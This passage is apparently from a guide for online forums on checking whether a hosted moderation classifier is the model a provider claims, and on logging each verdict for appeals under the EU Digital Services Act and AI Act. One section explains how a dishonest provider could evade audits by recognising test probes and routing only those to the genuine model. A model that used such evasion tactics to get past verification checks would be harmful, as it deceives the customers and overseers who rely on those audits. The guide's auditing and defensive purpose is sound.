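They averaged the test's power over substitution rates from 0% to 100%. The test averaged 0.39 against a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.21 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral it averaged about 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate, so it is of little use to a forum that suspects its provider of serving an 8-bit copy.

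### API-TAIL

Both tests compare the endpoint mainly with one reference set-up. But honest providers use different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and hidden system prompts, and they rarely document all of these. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test that tolerates such differences, to detect providers that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model.

The auditor needs one reply per prompt and a local copy of the weights. The local model reads each reply and calculates how surprising every token is. A token's surprisal, $s_t$, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. At temperature $T$, the model expects an average surprisal of $H_t$ with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The score for the whole reply is

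$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

A reply that the model could easily have written scores near 0. The auditor chooses the single temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to 0, which corrects for most differences that affect every reply. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3.

The auditor sets the alarm level by running the model locally under 16 to 19 settings that an honest provider might plausibly use. For each setting, the auditor finds the number of atypical replies that is exceeded in no more than 5% of simulated audits, and the highest of these numbers becomes the alarm level. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, this level was 7 out of 200, so an endpoint failed if it gave 8 or more atypical replies.

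Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 ordinary honest endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. The highest false-alarm rate was 0.069. With 200 calls and 10% substitution, the test had at least a 0.69 chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. The other three settings all involved the previous release of the same model.

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Power, short replies | Power, long replies |
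|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |

If the provider uses a substitute model for 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute. Nearly half of those 20 have to look atypical to trigger the alarm, and a model closely related to the claimed one may not produce that many atypical replies.

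When Mei and colleagues recalibrated the two older tests for the same range of honest settings, neither test had any power against the main substitutes at 10%. The recalibrated versions were the team's own adaptations, and Zhu and colleagues had designed their test for an auditor who knows the provider's settings. The result still shows how much power a test can lose when the auditor doesn't know those settings.

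API-TAIL also counts lower-precision weights among the honest settings. Three endpoints that served Qwen at 4 bits passed almost every time. A 4-bit copy of a safety classifier could therefore pass the test and still give different verdicts on borderline comments.

An audit costs less than $0.16 in calls and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU. The forum should check its contract first, because some providers restrict benchmarking.

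### How a provider could evade a test

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (April 2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues examined how well the methods then available worked against a provider that tries to avoid detection. They concluded that no software method was reliable in every case.

| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | A hidden instruction can change the answer, which rarely gives the exact version anyway |
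| Recognising its writing style | Quantized copies write too much like the original |
| Checking benchmark scores | Quantized copies score about the same, and a provider can recognise the questions |
| Comparing samples of text | Mixing in a small share of substituted replies hides the difference |
| Matching replies at temperature 0 | Honest hosts already differ in their software and arithmetic |
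| Comparing token probabilities | Many providers don't return them, and they vary with hardware |

A provider that recognises test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The forum can make its probes harder to recognise by using real comments with its usual policy attached. It should send them from its normal account, mixed in with live traffic, and replace some of them regularly.

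### Why a verdict reveals less than a paragraph

All three tests get their statistical power from the text a model generates. A 30-token reply has 30 places where an unusual word could appear, but a verdict is often one of two words. On traffic that is 7% unsafe, a verdict contains at most 0.37 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. Most of the forum's comments are so clearly harmless that almost any classifier would pass them, so those verdicts don't help identify which model was running.

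Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) prove in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that as the temperature approaches zero, one output token reveals almost nothing about a small change to the model unless two tokens are tied as the most likely output. With a tie, even a tiny change can affect the answer. Their method finds inputs that produce such ties by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that get different answers. It then compares the endpoint's answers to these inputs with its earlier ones, so it also works for closed models. For a classifier, comments near the decision boundary serve the same purpose.

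One-word answers can identify a model if the question allows many answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for things like a random colour or a number between 1 and 100, at temperature 1. For the number, Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47, Llama 3.3 most often answered 53, and Qwen3-Max always answered 42. The false-alarm and miss rates were both 7.3% with the full set of questions in four languages, and both 9.5% with 240 calls. Bruckner left out guard models and models that always reason before answering, so the forum can't assume these rates apply to gpt-oss-safeguard.

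Token probabilities can help distinguish two models that return the same verdict. At temperature 0, the genuine classifier and a substitute might both label the comment about broken legs "unsafe", but the first might give that label a probability of 0.97 and the second 0.80. For a reasoning model, the auditor can instead compare probabilities for the first token of the reasoning, because the final label is often nearly certain by the time the model writes it.

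Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built a test on this idea in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They send the letter "x" repeatedly, average the logarithm of each returned token probability, and compare the averages from two periods. The test can detect a single step of extra training, and running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they reached returned token probabilities.

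Over more than four months, the team found 37 suspected changes among 189 endpoints, 34 of them on open-weight models. The method can't distinguish a new model from new software. When the team asked two of the hosts, Lambda and Nebius, about suspected changes, both declined to give details.

### How many probes a forum needs

If the endpoint returns only verdicts, the forum can count how often they differ from those of its own trusted copy. Suppose the genuine model disagrees with the copy on 1% of probes because of ordinary variation, and a cheaper substitute disagrees on 8%. If the provider sends 10% of calls to the substitute, the expected disagreement is

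$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 8\% = 1.7\%.$$

Let $p_0$ be the normal rate (0.01) and $p_1$ the rate with substitution (0.017). For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of probes is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}500.$$

An endpoint serving only the named model would disagree on about 15 of the 1,500 probes, and the partly substituted one on about 26. The forum would flag the endpoint at 22 or more disagreements. It would need only a few dozen probes to detect full substitution, but about 5,600 to detect a 5% substitution rate.

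This calculation assumes the forum already knows the 1% rate. If it has to estimate that rate from a second endpoint it trusts, it needs to send about 3,400 probes to each endpoint.

The forum needs fewer probes if it chooses harder ones. Suppose that on comments near the boundary, the genuine model disagrees with the copy 5% of the time and the substitute disagrees 30% of the time. If the substitute answers 10% of requests, the disagreement rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, and about 540 probes are enough to detect the change. The forum has to measure the normal rate on the same kind of comment, because comparing the results with the 1% rate from ordinary traffic would cause a false alarm.

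Asking for a short explanation with each verdict would provide more text to test. But it changes the task and costs more, so the forum should request explanations in separate audit calls.

### Fraud and honest differences

A failed test shows that the outputs differ from the reference, but it does not prove that the provider cheated. An honest provider's outputs can differ because of the numerical precision it uses, its software or the instructions it adds to prompts. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that system prompts added by providers can make text-based tests wrongly indicate that an honest provider has substituted another model.

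In one live test by Zhu and colleagues, the older text comparison flagged Hugging Face's hosted version of Mistral in every trial because each reply was missing a space at the start. Once the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. API-TAIL produced similar errors when its list of honest settings left out penalties for repeated words, which Qwen's own developer seems to apply. That version of the test flagged the developer's endpoint in 27% of audits of short replies.

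Bruckner found that 10 of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model differed more in output than some pairs of different models. He also found that Palmyra X5, which Writer markets as its own model, was statistically indistinguishable from an open Qwen model on these questions. He presents both as findings about output and does not accuse anyone of fraud.

The forum should first repeat the test with the provider's documented settings, then compare the endpoint with a second trusted host. It can also resend the probes whose verdicts differed. If a fixed setting caused the differences, most of those verdicts should differ again. If the provider sends a random 10% of calls to another model, most will match on the next attempt, though verdicts on borderline comments may vary in either case.

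After that, the forum can send the provider its examples and ask for an explanation. It is honest to serve a quantized copy under a label that discloses the precision, even if the copy fails the test, but dishonest to bill for one model while knowingly serving another. Output alone can't show what the provider knew, so proving fraud requires other evidence, such as internal records or an admission. Either way, the forum can stop using the provider if the endpoint's verdicts are worse.

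### Why a passed test can't settle an appeal

If the endpoint passes in June, when the author of the removed comment appeals, the result describes only the calls in that test. The provider may have run a different model in March and corrected it since.

A test in March wouldn't have shown which model judged the comment about broken legs either. With the figures above, the forum would need about 33,000 probes to detect a provider that substitutes another model on 2% of calls. Such a provider could pass a 1,500-probe test, and the verdict on that comment could still have come from the other model.

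A failed test would also leave the individual verdict uncertain. If the provider had sent a random 10% of calls to a substitute, the March verdict would still have had a 90% chance of coming from the named model. Publishing the test results would help users judge the service, but for an appeal over one verdict, the forum needs evidence created when the model gave that verdict.

### Hardware attestation

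A trusted execution environment could provide evidence that the provider serves the model it names. It is a protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's owner can't secretly read or alter. The processor measures the software loaded there and signs a report of the measurements, which an outsider can check against the expected values.

Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could use this to prove which model it runs.

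1. The provider starts the inference software inside a protected virtual machine, with a GPU that supports the same protection.
2. The processor measures the operating system and the software. The software then checks the hash of the model's weights before loading them.
3. The software creates a cryptographic key inside the protected area, and the signed report vouches for that key.
4. The customer checks the report and opens an encrypted connection using the key. Replies over that connection must come from the measured software.

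When the forum received a verdict, it could then tell which weights had produced it. To prove this to an appeals body months later, it would also need the software to sign the policy, comment and verdict together. If the verdict came through a router, the router would have to pass on the signature unchanged, because the encrypted connection might end there.

The inference software has to be open source so that outsiders know what the measurements mean, but the weights can stay private. Anyone could compute the expected hash for gpt-oss-safeguard from its published files, while customers of a closed model could check only that the hash stays the same. Without attestation, customers have to trust the host to report a content hash like Replicate's accurately.

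Protection seems to slow the model only modestly. When Cai and colleagues served Llama 3 8B on an H100, protection lengthened the wait for the first token from 65 to 71 milliseconds. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by about 3%.

Some Intel and AMD processors have the necessary protection, as do Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Writing in April 2025, Cai and colleagues name no inference provider that sold attested answers, and they identify adoption as the main obstacle. A forum that wants attestation should ask hosts whether they offer it for the exact model the forum uses, or set it up on suitable rented hardware.

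With attestation, the forum has to trust the hardware maker instead of the provider. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust either, but according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, one such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. That is far too slow for checking comments as they arrive, though a forum might accept the delay for a few contested cases if its provider offered such proofs.

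## Recording which model judged each item

Without attestation, a forum that receives an appeal in June over a removal in March can rely only on what it saved in March. If it logged only the verdict and the name `openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b`, it may not be able to tell which endpoint judged the item, because several endpoints can share that name.

A few missing fields in the records can make it impossible to establish later whether a model changed. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) tested whether 20 models copy a user's stray remark into a text that the user asked them to edit. They tested most models on two kinds of remark in separate rounds, typically 38 days apart. Four models answered under a dated name in the first round and an alias in the second, and for two others the team had kept no records of individual calls from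 the first round. The team therefore couldn't establish whether these six models had changed between rounds, and a change in the service may explain part of the difference measured for them. The team could still rely on the other 14 models, 11 of which showed a significant effect, but a forum that has to defend a single verdict has no other results to rely on.

### A full record, field by field

| Field | What it shows | What it leaves open |
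|---|---|---|
| Item hash | Whether a text is the one the forum sent | Why the forum removed it |
| Policy version | Which rules applied | Whether the model followed them |
| Full prompt | Everything the forum sent | Text that a router or provider added |
| Requested model name | What the forum asked for | What ran |
| Returned model name | What the provider claims it ran | Whether the claim is true |
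| Router and provider | Which company answered, and after which fallbacks | Which of its servers answered |
| Request identifier | Where to find the call in the other company's records | Whether that company still has them |
| Fingerprint | Whether the reported set-up changed between calls | What the set-up was |
| Parameters | The temperature, seed, reasoning effort and output cap requested | Whether the provider applied them |
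| Raw answer and reason for stopping | What came back before parsing | Why the model gave that answer |
| Token probabilities | How close the decision was | Little is learned if the model reasoned first |
| Parser and threshold version | How the forum turned the answer into a verdict | Whether the threshold was a good one |
| Retries | How many attempts the verdict took | Attempts that a router made without reporting them |
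| Time | Which faults and updates could have affected the call | Whether they did |
| Source of the verdict | Whether a model, a filter or a default produced it | Whether it was right |

After deleting a comment, the forum can still use the item hash to check whether a copy supplied by the author is the text it judged, because changing even one character produces a different hash. An ordinary hash doesn't hide a short comment, since anyone who sees the log can hash a list of common insults and look for matches. A keyed hash prevents this because nobody can compute it without a secret key, as long as the forum stores that key separately from the log.

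A request identifier is useful only while the other company keeps its own record of the call. A forum that uses OpenRouter should therefore retrieve the router's record soon after the call and save it with the entry.

Each attempt needs its own entry, so that a retry does not overwrite the attempt before it. One model that Panthi and colleagues tested returned an empty answer on 27 of 1,500 calls at temperature 0, because its reasoning repeated itself until it reached the provider's limit. They switched off automatic retries in the client software, repeated the 27 calls at temperature 1.0 and got 25 answers. Because they had marked those answers and kept the failed calls, they could recalculate their results without the 27 calls and confirm that the conclusions held.

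Recording the time of each call lets the forum connect a verdict to a fault discovered later. When Anthropic published the dates of its serving faults in 2025, a customer with timestamps could list the calls made during those weeks but couldn't tell which had reached a faulty server. Abraham and Bucknall point out that no provider in their sample reveals in its response how it routed the request internally.

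The log should have a field for the source of each verdict, which is easy to overlook. The log may contain "unsafe" because the model wrote it, because a filter blocked the request, or because the forum's software enters "unsafe" when a reply is empty or cut off. Azure OpenAI, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't, according to Abraham and Bucknall. If a filter or a default produced the verdict, it would be false to say that the model judged the comment. The field should also mark verdicts that the forum copied from a moderator's earlier decision on the same text.

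The logs a company already keeps for performance won't contain a full record of each judgment. The request data that Li and colleagues used to compare providers included model and provider identifiers, timings, token counts, completion status and routing policy. A company can use those fields to explain a slow or expensive call, but to explain why an item was removed, it also needs the content policy and the model's answer.

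### How strong each kind of evidence is

From weakest to strongest, the evidence about which model gave a verdict is as follows.

1. **The requested name.** This comes from the forum's own code. It would be the same if a router had switched to a backup model.
2. **The returned name.** The provider fills in this field itself, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check it.
3. **A content hash.** A hash such as Replicate's is more precise than a name, but the forum still has to trust the host to report it accurately.
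4. **Attestation of the model server.** With a signed answer from attested software, the forum no longer needs to take the provider's word for what ran.

The router's record can be kept alongside the returned model name. It is good evidence of which company received the request, because the router sent it there, but it doesn't show which weights the company loaded. Attesting the router doesn't change this. *Verifiable AI Routers Cannot Prove Execution*, a page from the market-research firm Sacra, explains that EigenCloud can attest how its software forwarded a request, but the company that received it could still have used another version of the model.

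An audit of the endpoint from the same week can support the log entry but can't replace it.

All of this evidence usually sits in the forum's own log, which the forum could edit after an appeal arrives. It can rule this out by linking the entries. Let $r_i$ be the $i$-th entry and $H$ a hash function. With each entry the forum stores

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i),$$

and once a day it sends the latest $h_i$ to an outside party, such as an appeals body. Editing an old entry would change every later code, including those the outside party already has. This shows that the forum hasn't rewritten the entry since that day, but not that the entry was true in the first place. The forum should put only the keyed hash of the comment into $r_i$ and store the comment itself, and any answer that quotes it, separately. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain.

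### An appeal with a full record

On 3 March, the forum removed the post "Somebody should break his legs before Saturday". The author appealed in June, saying it was a joke between friends. A moderator then reviewed the log entry.

1. The hash matches the stored comment, so the text hasn't changed.
2. The policy in force on 3 March banned calls for violence against a person, and the saved prompt contains that policy in full.
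3. The forum requested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and allowed only provider A. The router's record names A and shows no failed attempts.
4. The raw answer is complete. It marks a violation and gives the reason that the comment calls for someone to be injured. The March version of the parser turns this answer into "unsafe" again.
5. The source field contains "model", which rules out a filter or a default.
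6. The forum's daily probes for 3 March had the usual number of changed verdicts, so there is no sign of a fault that day.

The moderator can now show the author what the forum asked, what answer it received and which company sent that answer, but can't show that A ran the published weights, because the only evidence for that is still A's own statement.

The record also doesn't show whether the removal was right. To decide that, the moderator has to read the comment in its thread, which the classifier never saw, and apply the March policy. If the thread clearly shows two friends teasing each other, the comment should go back up.

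### The same appeal without the provider's name

Now suppose that the router could choose between providers A and B, and the forum didn't record which one answered. In March, 70% of its requests went to A and 30% to B. The moderator reruns the comment many times on each endpoint. A returns "unsafe" in 95% of the runs and B in 20%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A gave the March verdict is

$$P(A \mid \text{unsafe}) = \frac{0.70 \times 0.95}{0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.665}{0.725} \approx 92\%.$$

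If the forum named A in every appeal like this one, it would name the wrong provider about one time in twelve.

The 92% also assumes that both endpoints still behave as they did in March. If B flagged the comment in 80% of runs then and has since become more lenient, the correct figure is 73%. The traffic shares must also be right for the time the comment was judged. If A was short of capacity that evening and got only 30% of requests, the probability falls to 67%, even if neither endpoint has changed. The moderator can't check either assumption in June.

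The missing name also affects how much a moderator should trust the verdict. If A judged the comment, the verdict was typical of that endpoint. But if B did, the moderator would have good reason to doubt it, because B gives that answer only one time in five and a second call would probably have let the comment through. Logging the endpoint's name would have made the calculation unnecessary.

### Why a rerun is weak evidence

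A rerun in June tests the service as it is in June, even if the forum uses a dated model name. *The name is not the model*, an online post about harmful requests, includes an extreme case of behavior changing under a dated name. One dated snapshot of Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached through OpenRouter, complied with 57% of the prompts in each of the first two tests, then with 35%, 39% and 19% in later tests, all within twelve days. The model was answering requests, not classifying them, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a safety classifier changes its verdicts. They are still a reason not to assume that a hosted model has stayed the same for three months.

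A rerun can also give a different result when nothing has changed. *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, a preprint covering 4,104 experiments on eight models, reports that at temperature 0 with fixed seeds, hosted models reproduced their own outputs 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models running locally. Verdicts should vary less than full outputs, but a moderator still can't count on a rerun to reproduce the original verdict.

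A matching verdict barely helps to identify the model that judged an item. Suppose the named model flags a comment as unsafe in 95% of runs and a cheaper substitute flags it in 90%. If a moderator was already 90% sure that the named model had judged the comment, seeing an "unsafe" verdict raises this only to 90.5%.

The stored raw answer is better evidence than a rerun because it is what the forum received in March. If the forum discovers that its parser ignored violations whenever the model returned the 1 as text instead of a number, it can run a corrected parser over the stored answers and find every comment the forum wrongly let through. If it had kept only the verdicts, it would have to classify all those comments again, possibly with a different version of the model. With stored scores, it can also count how many removals a higher threshold would have prevented.

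Higton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their political texts, and recommend that researchers report raw responses with the fullest metadata available. The reasons given in a raw response can help a moderator spot a misreading, such as a quotation mistaken for a threat, but they may not be what determined the label.

A rerun is more informative when the forum hosts its own copy of the model and has kept the whole set-up unchanged, as Suzuki did. On an ordinary hosted endpoint, a rerun mainly shows how the service treats such comments now.

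### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how online services handle users' content. The description below follows the text as adopted in 2022 and published by the Council of the EU.

Article 17 requires a forum that removes a comment to give the author a clear and specific statement of reasons. If the forum removed the comment for breaking its own rules, it must identify the rule and explain why the comment breaks it. If it used automated means to find the comment or decide what to do with it, the statement must include information on that use. Small forums have this duty too, but it applies only when the forum has the author's contact details, and it doesn't cover deceptive high-volume advertising.

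Article 17 doesn't list the model's name or version among the required contents. An author could argue for including it, since the list is a minimum and the statement must be as "precise and specific as reasonably possible". But on the wording alone, a forum appears to meet the requirement on automated means by explaining that a classifier flagged the comment and that no person reviewed the removal. The forum needs a record of where the verdict came from to say this truthfully.

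Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, starting from the day they learn of the decision. A user could therefore complain about the 3 March removal until early September. People who reported a comment can also complain if the forum left it up, so a "safe" verdict on a reported comment needs a record as well. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and those decisions can't be fully automated, so the forum couldn't just send the comment to a second classifier and accept its verdict.

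Article 21 also lets a user take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases, and its decision doesn't bind either side. Articles 20 and 21 exempt micro and small enterprises, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets.

Larger platforms must also publish a moderation report at least once a year, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. They submit their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that *Automated Transparency* (2024) analyses.

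The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a standard template for the yearly reports. The template includes accuracy, precision and recall, in separate rows for each type of moderation system, for example each classifier. It includes recall on automatically removed content, but to calculate recall a platform needs a labelled sample of what the classifier left up as well as the removed comments.

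The template has no field for the model version, so one row can combine results from several versions. Suppose a classifier removes 60,000 comments from January to September with a precision of 90%. After an update, it removes another 40,000 by December with a precision of 70%. The report would give a precision of 82% for the year, and a user whose comment disappeared in November could not tell from it that three in ten removals at that time were mistakes. The platform could explain this in the column for contextual information, but only if it logged which version made each removal.

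### Whether the AI Act adds a logging duty

The logging duty in the EU's AI Act probably doesn't apply to a forum's classifier. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

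The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Forum moderation isn't on the list, but employment is, so an employer that used the same classifier to judge its staff's messages could fall into the high-risk category. The firm adds that under the Commission's draft guidelines, having a person involved doesn't by itself take a system out of that category.

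Where the duty applies, both the company that puts the system on the market and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. According to *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), a guide by the software vendor FireTail, exporting logs by hand doesn't satisfy the Act.

The Act is much less specific about what a log must contain. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes logs must serve, which include identifying risks and substantial modifications and monitoring the system after its release. A log without the model version could hardly show when someone modified the system, but the AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The Act's only detailed list applies to certain biometric identification systems. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* summarises that list,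 which covers periods of use, the reference database, the inputs that led to a search and the people who oversaw the system, but not the model version.

None of these provisions expressly requires a platform to name the model version that produced a verdict. A forum that records the version does so because it can't answer an appeal properly without that record.

### How long to keep the record

A complete log stores the worst things people wrote alongside their identities, so the forum shouldn't keep everything forever. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, has advice for companies under the AI Act that also suits a forum. It recommends logging no more than the law's purposes require, replacing names with codes where possible, and documenting the fields so that someone can assess the privacy risk.

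The forum can keep different parts of the record for different periods.

| What to keep | How long |
|---|---|
| Raw answers for comments that nobody flagged or reported | 30 days, then a random sample for measuring errors |
| Text, prompt and raw answer for removed or reported comments | Seven months, or until any appeal ends |
| Hashes, versions, provider, time and verdict | Two years |
| Policies, prompts and parsers | As long as any entry refers to them |

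Seven months covers the six-month complaint period with some margin. A complaint from the last week of that period could lead to an outside dispute lasting another 180 days, so the forum has to suspend deletion as soon as a complaint arrives. Article 21 sets no deadline for users to start a dispute, which is one reason to keep the compact entries longer. The periods in the table are suggestions, and data-protection law may require shorter ones. Transparency reports must stay public for at least five years, so the forum should save the totals behind them before it deletes the entries.

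If someone reports an old comment after the forum has deleted the raw answer, the forum loses little, because it has to make a new decision on the report anyway and that decision gets its own record.

Deleting the comment's text doesn't remove every copy. The model may have quoted the comment in its explanation, and the text may also remain in the saved prompt, error messages, backups and test sets built from old logs. All of these need the same access limits and deletion dates.

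Merely possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in many countries, and a log that copies every flagged item could accumulate it. The forum should agree on a procedure with a lawyer before the first case. The ordinary log can keep a keyed hash, the category, the time and the verdict, while the material goes only where national rules on reporting and preservation allow.

Automatic deletion can remove information the forum later needs. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities and provide all relevant information available. If the comment about broken legs turned out to be a real threat, the forum would need the text and the account details, so a moderator should be able to exempt an item from deletion.

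### A minimal record for a small forum

A forum run by two volunteers can save the policy, prompt template, parameters, routing instructions, parser and threshold together in one numbered configuration file, and create a new file with a new number whenever any of these changes. Instead of fifteen separate fields, the log entry for each comment then needs only the file's number.

```json
{
  "comment_id": "48213",
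  "comment_hash": "9f2c61d0...",
  "time": "2027-03-03T18:42:07Z",
  "config": "14",
  "model_requested": "openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b",
  "model_returned": "openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b",
  "provider": "provider-a",
  "request_id": "gen-7b1e...",
  "raw_answer": "{\"violation\": 1}",
  "verdict": "unsafe",
  "source": "model"
}
```

The forum writes one such entry for every attempt, including failed ones. An entry with a short explanation from the model takes up about a kilobyte, so a million entries need about a gigabyte. If the provider returns a fingerprint or token probabilities, the forum can save those too, but it should add the provider's name and the raw answer first, because it can't recover those two later.
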